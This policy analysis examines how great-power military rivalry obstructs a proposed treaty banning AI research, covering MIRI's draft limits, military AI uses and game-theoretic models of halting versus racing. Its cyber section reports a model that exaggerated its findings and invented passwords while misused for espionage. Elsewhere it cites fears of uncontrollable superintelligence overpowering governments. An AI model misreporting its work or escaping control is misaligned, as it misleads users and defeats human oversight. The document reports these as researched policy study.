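# Great-power military competition as an obstacle to a global treaty banning AI research

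## What would the treaty ban, and why is military rivalry said to block it?

A proposed global treaty banning AI research would require governments to stop work that makes general-purpose artificial intelligence more capable, and to make companies and universities on their territory stop too. No such treaty exists. Supporters fear that developers will build systems far more capable than people and lose control of them, which at worst could cause human extinction. Some opponents doubt the danger. Others take it seriously but think the treaty is hopeless because the United States, China and Russia count on AI for military strength. They argue that none of these countries will give up the research while its rivals might be continuing it in secret.

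In this debate, a research ban is a treaty rule against research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. General-purpose AI means systems such as the models behind ChatGPT, which can write software, translate and answer exam questions with one underlying program. The ban may still allow existing systems and narrow ones, which each do a single job, such as reading X-rays. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, but campaigners for a ban use the word in the narrower sense.

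Developers train a frontier model by using specialised chips to run vast amounts of data through a network of numbers, repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the output improves. Compute is the computing power this takes. Engineers measure it either as a total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or as a stock of hardware, usually in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, and any set of chips with the same capacity counts as one H100-equivalent. People who draft treaties are interested in compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

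Verification is how one party to a treaty gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. In nuclear arms control, countries have done this by photographing missile silos from orbit and sending inspectors to bases.

### How much to ban

The broadest proposals would have everyone give up the technology entirely or almost entirely. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. They trace the call to abandon it back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who wanted people to declare war on machines before machines destroyed humanity. A writer named Berglas later proposed that governments outlaw more powerful processors and destroy the existing ones, but has since abandoned the idea as unworkable.

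The narrowest proposals would ban only superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed. Miotti (2026) notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the signers include Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for such a ban, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on the principle of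 "trust but verify". The case for thinking this is feasible is that advanced chips come from a very short supply chain and the data centres that use them draw as much power as small cities.

A middle option would halt frontier research and large training runs but leave most other AI alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed text of this kind, with fifteen draft articles and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California.

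Once written as a specific rule, a ban on superintelligence alone is closer to a halt to frontier research than it sounds. No one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the rule has to limit something else that inspectors can observe before the dangerous system exists. Miotti's essay proposes no numerical limit. Scher and colleagues propose several, and although their stated purpose is also just to prevent superintelligence, these limits would stop most of what frontier companies do when they build a new model.

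### The MIRI draft

The draft rests on chip controls and research restrictions. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only | A week to two years on 16 H100 chips |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
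| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Covers large upgrades to models that predate the agreement |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities | 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

Post-training is any further training after the first big round. It has its own, lower limit because developers have already released the weights (the trained numbers) of many large models for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those weights, but they can try to stop people from improving the models much.

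Under the agreement, a new general-purpose model would be limited to less than a tenth of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that a limit set too high might be impossible to correct later. They describe all their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

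Chip controls would work in stages. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would find every cluster above the limit and place it in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely if they had to be moved. Officials would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making them. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones.

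The treaty would restrict research into methods that would significantly improve the abilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut the compute needed to build it. It would also restrict research into better AI chips, better ways of making them, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites to escape notice. An international technical body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which would be prohibited. States could not conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, which they think would make enforcement easier.

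The draft treaty would let people keep using the chatbots they have. It would also let research continue on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The technical body could license training runs above the ceiling for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars. The list of permitted applications does not include weapons, though its catch-all for specialised uses would seem to cover software that only steers a drone. None of the fifteen articles forbids armed forces from using the models they already have.

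Military computing would still be subject to inspection under the draft. Intelligence agencies and armed forces may own data centres well above the limit for purposes unrelated to AI, and they may not want foreigners inside. Sensitive sites could therefore have more automated monitoring and less physical access, but Scher and colleagues insist that someone verify what the machines are doing. They concede that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if parties came to see it as unfair.

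These measures would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. The main condition for lifting the halt is progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

### Why controlling chips is not enough

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and policing only hardware would be simpler. They include the restrictions because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute. Past trends suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year.

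A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as models need less compute to train. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP on the day the agreement starts, ten times the permitted maximum. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it drops below the maximum in just over two years. The limit on unmonitored clusters weakens in the same way. After three years (a 27-fold reduction), less than one H100 could do the work that initially took sixteen. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think no one should.

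The compute needed can also drop suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body that had planned for a steady decline would get little warning of another such invention. A wholly different approach to AI might also need far fewer chips than current methods, in which case counting chips would reveal very little.

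Research restrictions also depend on chip controls, because otherwise developers could still gain by scaling up methods they already know. But chip controls need the research restrictions too, and those are the hardest part of the treaty to check because ideas are much harder to inspect than chips.

### Why one holdout matters

Most arms treaties can survive if a few countries don't take part. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) remains in force despite the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and of North Korea, which left. But if supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, a single success anywhere in building it would defeat the ban's purpose.

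The United States and China come first because most frontier development happens there. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt on the rest of the world, the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the existing frontier. Scher and colleagues leave open how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

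Russia is not a centre of frontier AI on the scale of the United States or China, but it matters because it is a nuclear power with a veto in the United Nations Security Council, so Washington and Beijing could not easily coerce it if it sheltered its own AI project. MIRI-linked drafts differ on whether Russia has a seat from the start. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text with the same main training limits, provides for a fifteen-member council that reserves seats for Russia and the other four permanent members of the Security Council and decides most questions by majority. The November 2025 version starts with a council of only the United States and China, each with a veto. A smaller council can act faster, but Russia would have to accept rules written by its rivals.

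### How the objection took shape

The modern argument about giving up AI began with an advocate of doing so, Bill Joy, then chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His essay "Why the future doesn't need us" (Wired, 2000) argued for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines. Joy called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. But the essay presents profit, rather than military demand, as the driving force behind the new technologies. Companies were developing them, whereas governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, and there was no enemy like the one that had spurred the Manhattan Project.

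Joy expected limits on the new technologies to be harder to verify than limits on nuclear technology. In 1945 the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were fairly easy to separate, and radioactivity made weapons tests detectable. The new technologies had both civilian and military uses, and checking gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work. Joy expected verification to need something like the arrangements for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, along with new protection for trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would also need to adopt an ethical oath and be willing to report violations. The *Wired* essay calls verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one", and cites the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally as proof that states can give up dangerous work.

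Ten years later, the law professor John McGinnis focused on the military in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He noted that the American fleet of Predator drones had grown from ten in 2001 to 180 by the end of 2007, and predicted that robots might do most of the fighting within twenty-five years. If the United States alone gave up AI, he argued, it would only increase the incentive for "rogue nations" to pursue it. He thought a global agreement would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea showed how hard it was to talk such governments out of nuclear arms, and international institutions were already unable to verify a ban on making them.

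McGinnis argues that a ban on AI research would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb takes heavy infrastructure and can be built in relatively few ways, whereas many routes might lead to powerful AI and a researcher could follow one "in a garage". He argues that an oath by scientists would not help, because many governments would forbid them to honour it. He calls verification of a global treaty a "nonstarter" and recommends that the United States fund research into safe AI instead.

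McGinnis reached that verdict by weighing the drawbacks of a ban against a danger the essay treats as manageable, because McGinnis thought the fear of uncontrollable machines was overblown. McGinnis also limits the verdict to the technology and geopolitics of the time. Frontier training now takes thousands of specialised chips, which is far beyond a garage project. But according to the MIRI draft, unchecked algorithmic progress would eventually make AI development in a garage possible.

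Sotala and Yampolskiy treat regulation and relinquishment separately. On regulation, they report the worry that the first country to build AGI would pull far ahead of the rest in wealth and military power, so limits on research might only spur rivals to go faster. They also cite the economist James Miller, who argues that even if every nation wanted to avoid a race, most would break the treaty because a secret programme would be so easy to run. In his account, a state that saw a rival close to success might even launch a nuclear first strike.

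They also record doubts on the other side. Cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested that AGI might be destabilising enough to make leaders cooperate more than usual, and that machines could serve as inspectors, reporting treaty violations without revealing any other secrets they saw. The writer Gwern Branwen had noted that progress in computing depended on a few expensive chip factories, which regulators could find and nobody could build in secret. This was an early version of the idea behind MIRI's chip controls.

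Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey ends with cautious support for international regulation, since an arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected relinquishment because they knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology, and saw no theoretical reason to expect one. Sotala was working at MIRI at the time. McGinnis had also cited the institute, under its old name of the Singularity Institute, as an organisation that considered relinquishment infeasible. MIRI has now written the treaty. Its draft exempts narrow AI and provides for the treaty's eventual end, so it differs somewhat from the relinquishment rejected in the survey, but the institute's position has still changed considerably.

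### The argument, step by step

Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. Research that makes AI more capable gives a large military advantage to the state that leads in it.
2. A state that stops while its rivals carry on loses that advantage to them.
3. No state can check well enough whether its rivals have really stopped.
4. Nobody can punish a great power severely enough to make it keep the rules.
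5. Therefore the great powers will either refuse to sign a research ban or sign it and cheat.

McGinnis states the claims about military advantage and verification most plainly, and Miller's scenario connects them to cheating. The claim about punishment has the least support in these texts. McGinnis hints at it in remarks on Iran and North Korea, but both countries are much weaker than the United States, China or Russia.

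Military advantage alone would not be enough to block a treaty. If every party could see that the others had stopped, each would keep roughly its old position relative to the rest. Poor verification makes a joint halt risky. Punishment is a separate problem, which arises when everyone can see a violation but the violator is too strong to punish effectively.

Supporters of a ban usually dispute the first step of the argument. Miotti holds that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to build a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. An AI that nobody controls would not help the army that owns its data centre. This objection concerns superintelligence, but a research ban would also stop work on weaker systems that commanders might well control and want.

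If the great powers refuse to sign, the race continues as before. A state that signs and cheats may gain the lead over those that comply, and they may not find out until it is too late to catch up.

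## What military advantage do states expect from AI research?

The objection to a ban begins with the claim that AI research gives a large military advantage to the state that leads in it. That claim combines two benefits, making better use of the AI that armed forces already have and getting more capable general-purpose models. A research ban would take away only the second. How much the great powers would give up by signing therefore depends on how much each military use relies on further progress in general-purpose models, which varies a good deal.

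### Intelligence and targeting

Satellites, drones and intercepted signals produce far more material than human analysts can look at. Image-recognition software can search the pictures for vehicles or missile launchers, and language models can summarise reports and suggest which weapon to use on which target. The main gain is time, because an army that finds a launcher within minutes can hit it before it moves.

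American exercises suggest that AI also saves a great deal of labour. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data on one screen and marks possible targets. A targeting team of about twenty people could roughly match a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of that gain came from narrow image recognition and better data-sharing, which a ban on general AI research would not affect.

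The next step would rely on general-purpose AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects" in the January AI strategy of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). One project, Agent Network, is meant to build AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from spotting a target to destroying it. Hegseth gave the project leaders six months to produce a first demonstration, which is still far from running a real campaign.

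### Autonomous drones

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that loses the link usually misses. With terminal guidance, the operator picks a target while the link still works, and an onboard computer then tracks the target and steers the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but the difference is so large that there would probably still be an improvement even if the figures were off by a fair amount.

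The software behind it does one narrow job on a cheap chip after a person has chosen the target, and it draws little on frontier AI. Both armies also defeat jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Large swarms that divide up targets among themselves and fight without human direction are still mostly a forecast.

Numbers and organisation have mattered at least as much as software. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026) reports that the Russian navy began setting up regiments for unmanned systems in July 2026. Russia's Rubikon centre supports drone operations at the front and directs research on new models, so lessons from combat reach the designers quickly. China's armed forces are particularly interested in Rubikon. In the United States, Hegseth expects to deal with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years,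 Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. A research ban would not stop any of these countries from building such drones.

### Cyber operations and code-breaking

Cyber operations depend much more on general models. Breaking into a computer usually means finding a flaw in its software and writing a program to exploit it, and a model that is good at ordinary programming tends to be good at both. Defenders can use the same model to find the flaw first and fix it.

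States have already used foreign companies' commercial models for espionage. The American company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming assistant, which runs on its Claude model, to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90 per cent of the work. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or made up passwords, and the group got into only a few of its targets.

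*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes a July 2026 result in which a general AI model contributed to cryptography research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or issued a software update, so anyone who can forge them can pass off malicious software as genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

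Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. If the strength of a 128-bit key is halved, the attack would need about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, or roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no secrets, and its designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack does not show that AI can break the codes that now protect military traffic. But an intelligence agency with sole access to a model that could find the attack might have kept it secret, waited for the world to adopt HAWK and then forged signatures. Breaking cryptography is the one military use of AI where even a few months' lead in general models could plausibly matter and a rival might never find out.

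### Weapons design and automated research

AI could speed up weapons design by proposing many variants, testing them in simulation and discarding the bad ones before anyone builds a prototype. Two of Hegseth's seven projects pursue this. Ender's Foundry is meant to improve combat simulations, and Open Arsenal is meant to shorten the path from technical intelligence about an enemy to a weapon that exploits it, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Hours may be realistic for software, such as a new jamming pattern, but a new missile still needs materials, test flights and a production line. The strategy gives aims for this work but no results.

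Automating AI research is the most speculative of the expected advantages and potentially the largest. AI companies already use their models heavily in their own work. If models could take over most of the research, a company could run thousands of copies at once, and each improvement would speed up the next. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that automated researchers could make a decade of progress in AI algorithms in a year or less.

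The HAWK attack is a small example of automated research with security value, but it involved one problem in a field where a computer can check much of the work. By contrast, nobody has demonstrated a feedback loop that would turn a lead of a few months into a lasting military advantage. Research into such a loop is exactly the kind a ban would forbid.

### What the three governments plan and spend

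The United States has published the most detail. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested a total of about $1.45 trillion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". The last column below shows how the rules of the MIRI draft treaty would apply to each part of that request.

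| Part of the request | $ billion | Likely effect of the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, defences against drones, and their logistics | 53.6 | Small |
| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 | Large: monitoring of all but the smallest clusters, and no big training runs |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Unknown, because the details are secret |
| Extra money for the seven projects | 0.5 | Existing models stay, but major upgrades stop |

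Little of the drone money is closely related to general AI research. The Pentagon would spend $16.9 billion on buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion on stopping enemy ones and $13.5 billion on logistics. "Collaborative autonomy", the part closest to AI research, would get $4.5 billion.

A treaty would mainly affect the money for computing. The Pentagon plans regional computing centres at home and abroad, including what it calls a "strategic training core", and portable units in containers for use near the fighting. The MIRI draft would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. It is hard to see how a container that moves with an army could meet that requirement. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, even a tenth of the $46 billion would buy nearly 150,000 chips.

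All of this was a request, and the whole $102.5 billion falls within a $350 billion portion. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that this portion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a budget bill. In October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems, and Oliverio notes that it is unclear how much this sum overlaps with the April request.

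The latest American step is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander to build unmanned systems cheaply and in quantity. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Congress would have to authorise the command, though according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it does not.

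China expects AI to bring about what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. The Pentagon's latest report on China's military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, says China believes the next revolution in military affairs will come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing. Official Chinese statements are consistent with this. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually establish an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Janes, a defence publisher, reports that China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–30 also prioritizes the shift. American officials say that in 2024 China invested in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision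 support, cyber operations and information campaigns, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

It is unclear how much China spends on military AI. China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* reports a proposed total defence budget of about 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.9 billion), though many foreign analysts think the true total is higher. On the published figures, the American request for AI and autonomy equals more than a third of China's total defence budget.

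Russia planned to spend about 12.9 trillion roubles (roughly $160 billion) on national defence in 2026, but it keeps a large share of its military budget secret, so outsiders can only guess at its spending on AI. Its recent innovations are mostly in drones and the units that fly them, and in late 2025 it made its unmanned forces a separate branch of the military. On this evidence, Russia would give up less than the United States or China if frontier research stopped, because less of its military strength comes from that research. It might still refuse a ban for other reasons, including the inspections.

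### Why the military part cannot easily be cut out

The Pentagon plans to buy access to general models trained by companies rather than build a frontier model from scratch for each purpose. The military runs a copy of a company's model on its own secure network, connects it to its own data and perhaps adjusts it for particular jobs. Most of the model's ability comes from the original training, which also serves office workers and students. A treaty therefore can't easily ban military AI and leave civilian AI alone, or do the reverse, as it could if armed forces built their own.

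Hegseth's strategy ties the military closely to commercial AI development. It directs officials to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to give all three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. New contracts must allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier's terms cannot rule out lawful military applications. Annett and Giordano mention plans to run Grok, the commercial chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks. If a ban stopped companies from training better models, the military would stop receiving these upgrades.

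China also wants technology to flow from civilian firms to its armed forces. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* found that the new plan calls for "green channels" to speed cutting-edge civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It is the first plan under Xi to do so.

Older arms treaties rarely had to restrict a general technology. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that agreements of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries restricted particular weapons, such as poison gas and submarines, or how armies could use them. None tried to hold back chemistry or the internal combustion engine. They compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing to "No industrialization". A MIRI-style research ban is narrower because it leaves existing and specialised AI legal, but it would still restrict a general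 technology to prevent one of its possible results.

Exempting military research would probably wreck the treaty. A defence laboratory that trained a much larger model to plan supply convoys would also have a model that could write software, find flaws in codes and help with AI research. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe civilian and military AI as deeply integrated and often functionally identical. They would prefer leading states and companies to agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. Such standards might help with limits on particular weapons, but they would not stop anyone from making the underlying general model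 more capable, which is what supporters of a ban are worried about.

### Would a lead be decisive?

In the boldest version of the military case, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He argues that automated research would spread from AI to weapons and could let the leader disable a rival's nuclear forces before they were launched. If he is right, a conventional army and existing weapons would not protect the country that came second.

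In his contribution to the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks artificial general intelligence is unlikely to make possible either a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear-armed state or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, with a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and prepare other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

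Fearon's argument is strongest for AI that produces better versions of known weapons. It is harder to apply to superintelligence in the campaigners' sense, because nobody can say in advance what such a system might invent. But the burden of proof should fall on those who predict a decisive advantage, and so far they have offered only a forecast. An attacker would also need great confidence in that forecast, since it could lose several cities if the attack failed even slightly.

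Another reply is that using a technology widely and well matters more than being first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the economic case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which transform many industries over decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, yet the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding credits the large American supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread new production methods across the economy. On this view, a country with the best AI laboratory can still lose to one whose firms and government offices use good AI widely.

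Michael Horowitz, who co-edited the RAND collection, had applied similar reasoning to war in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan used it more effectively in the Second World War because they had built their naval tactics around carrier aircraft. The Royal Navy still treated these aircraft largely as support for battleships.

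The American record with drones fits this pattern. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 the programme was struggling without steady funding or a permanent home, according to Defense One (2026), and late that year the Pentagon folded it into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group's requested budget then rose about 240-fold in a single year, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Money alone will not supply trained operators or a workable plan for using the drones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has complained that the department has historically underused AI, according to Annett and Giordano.

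China has had similar trouble. Xi has pushed for years to move civilian technology into the armed forces, but Tang finds that progress has lagged and that civilian firms are still being excluded from the defence supply chain. He reads the new "green channels" as a sign that the ordinary channels don't work well. He also warns that China's forces improved substantially over the past decade despite these inefficiencies, and could make another leap if the new plan succeeds.

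If Ding and Horowitz are right, the great powers would lose less military advantage from a research ban than their leaders suppose. Their armed forces have barely integrated the AI models they already have, and could spend years doing so even if no better ones were developed. Military competition would continue, but its outcome would depend on manufacturing and troop training.

This argument has limits. The historical cases took decades and depended on people learning new skills, whereas capable AI agents might do much of the work of adoption themselves. Cyber operations also need far less reorganisation than carrier warfare, so a small team with a better model could use it almost at once. The diffusion view seems right about most military uses demonstrated so far, but it is much less certain for automated research or superintelligence.

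### Why a mistaken belief could still block a treaty

Governments decide whether to sign a treaty based on what they expect from the technology, and their expectations may be wrong. Lamberth and Scharre find that states resist limits on weapons they consider valuable, however much harm those weapons do. Most governments have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which cause far more suffering. States may not know how useful a new technology will be, and they tend to keep their options open until they do.

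Public statements from the United States, Russia and China all present AI as a source of national or military power. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It also directs officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", which is nearly the opposite of the campaigners' view. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Xi has made intelligent technology part of his plan for the armed forces. Some of these statements are meant to win over legislators and generals. But a leader who has described AI as the key to victory will find it awkward to agree to a ban on further research, whatever he privately thinks.

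Beliefs about a rival can have the same effect. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Even if an AI-enabled first strike is infeasible, a government that fears its rival is close to one could act on that fear. Secrecy makes such fears harder to dispel. Chinese planners can read that the Pentagon wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but not what the money would buy, and cautious planners will assume it is something dangerous.

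Such beliefs could in principle change in favour of a treaty. If leaders came to think that nobody could control superintelligence, they would stop counting it as a military asset. Disappointing results from military AI might also lead them to value it less. But delay works against a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces have integrated it and come to rely on it for defence. Hegseth has ordered his department to reconsider funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy, so American forces may soon find it hard to plan a war without these technologies.

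## Would a power gain by continuing while its rival stops?

A government could want a research ban to work and still break it, because it cannot be sure what its rivals are doing. Political scientists call the broader problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. The others respond with similar steps, and all of them can end up worse off even if none wanted more than it already had. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account.

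One of Jervis's examples is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, British leaders saw a weapon aimed at them. They were partly right, but they often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet. AI raises the same problem, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in a rival's too.

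Planners can make the dilemma worse by leaving out an option. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would. The argument that America must build superintelligence because China otherwise will also omits the possibility that neither builds it.

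### Two models of the choice

Whether a joint halt could last depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept silent. The stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, is more hopeful. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers a share of the stag, so nobody has a reason to leave unless he expects someone else to.

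Suppose two powers must each decide whether to halt AI research or race. The table gives the payoff to one of them. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5, or 3 if the shared danger is large | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival halts and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had halted.

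Suppose that racing brings a serious risk of a disaster that would also hit the racer, and that this lowers the prize for racing alone to 3. Halting is now better against a rival that halts, while racing is still better against one that races. This is a stag hunt, in which the right choice depends on how much a power trusts its rival to halt. If the rival halts with probability p, halting is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Halting is therefore better when p is greater than two-thirds.

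The danger would also lower the payoffs in the right-hand column, because a rival's accident hurts everyone. Lowering both by the same amount would leave the answer at two-thirds. But if two racers were much more likely to cause the disaster than one, a joint race could become the worst outcome. Jervis notes that the game then turns into Chicken, in which each side gives way if it is sure the other will not. A government then has a reason to look stubborn, and might announce that it will never halt, hoping that its rival will halt alone.

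The fear of exploitation matters most in Jervis's account. In the example, halting alone might bring −10 instead of 0, because the loser would fall under its rival's power. A state would then need to be at least 92 per cent sure that its rival would halt before doing so itself, even with the payoff for racing alone still at 3. American officials had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. Likewise, a government that shares Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike could halt with less trust in its rival than one that shares Aschenbrenner's fears.

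### What the chance of getting caught changes

Under a treaty, a state that wanted to carry on would do so in secret. Suppose its rival complies and has a probability d of discovering the cheating in time, after which both race and get 2. If the rival never finds out, the cheat gets a prize T. Cheating is then worth 2d + T(1 − d) on average, against 4 for complying, so it does not pay if

d ≥ (T − 4)/(T − 2).

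The minimum chance of discovery required is one-third for a prize of 5 and seven-ninths, or 78 per cent, for a prize of 11. It approaches certainty as the prize grows.

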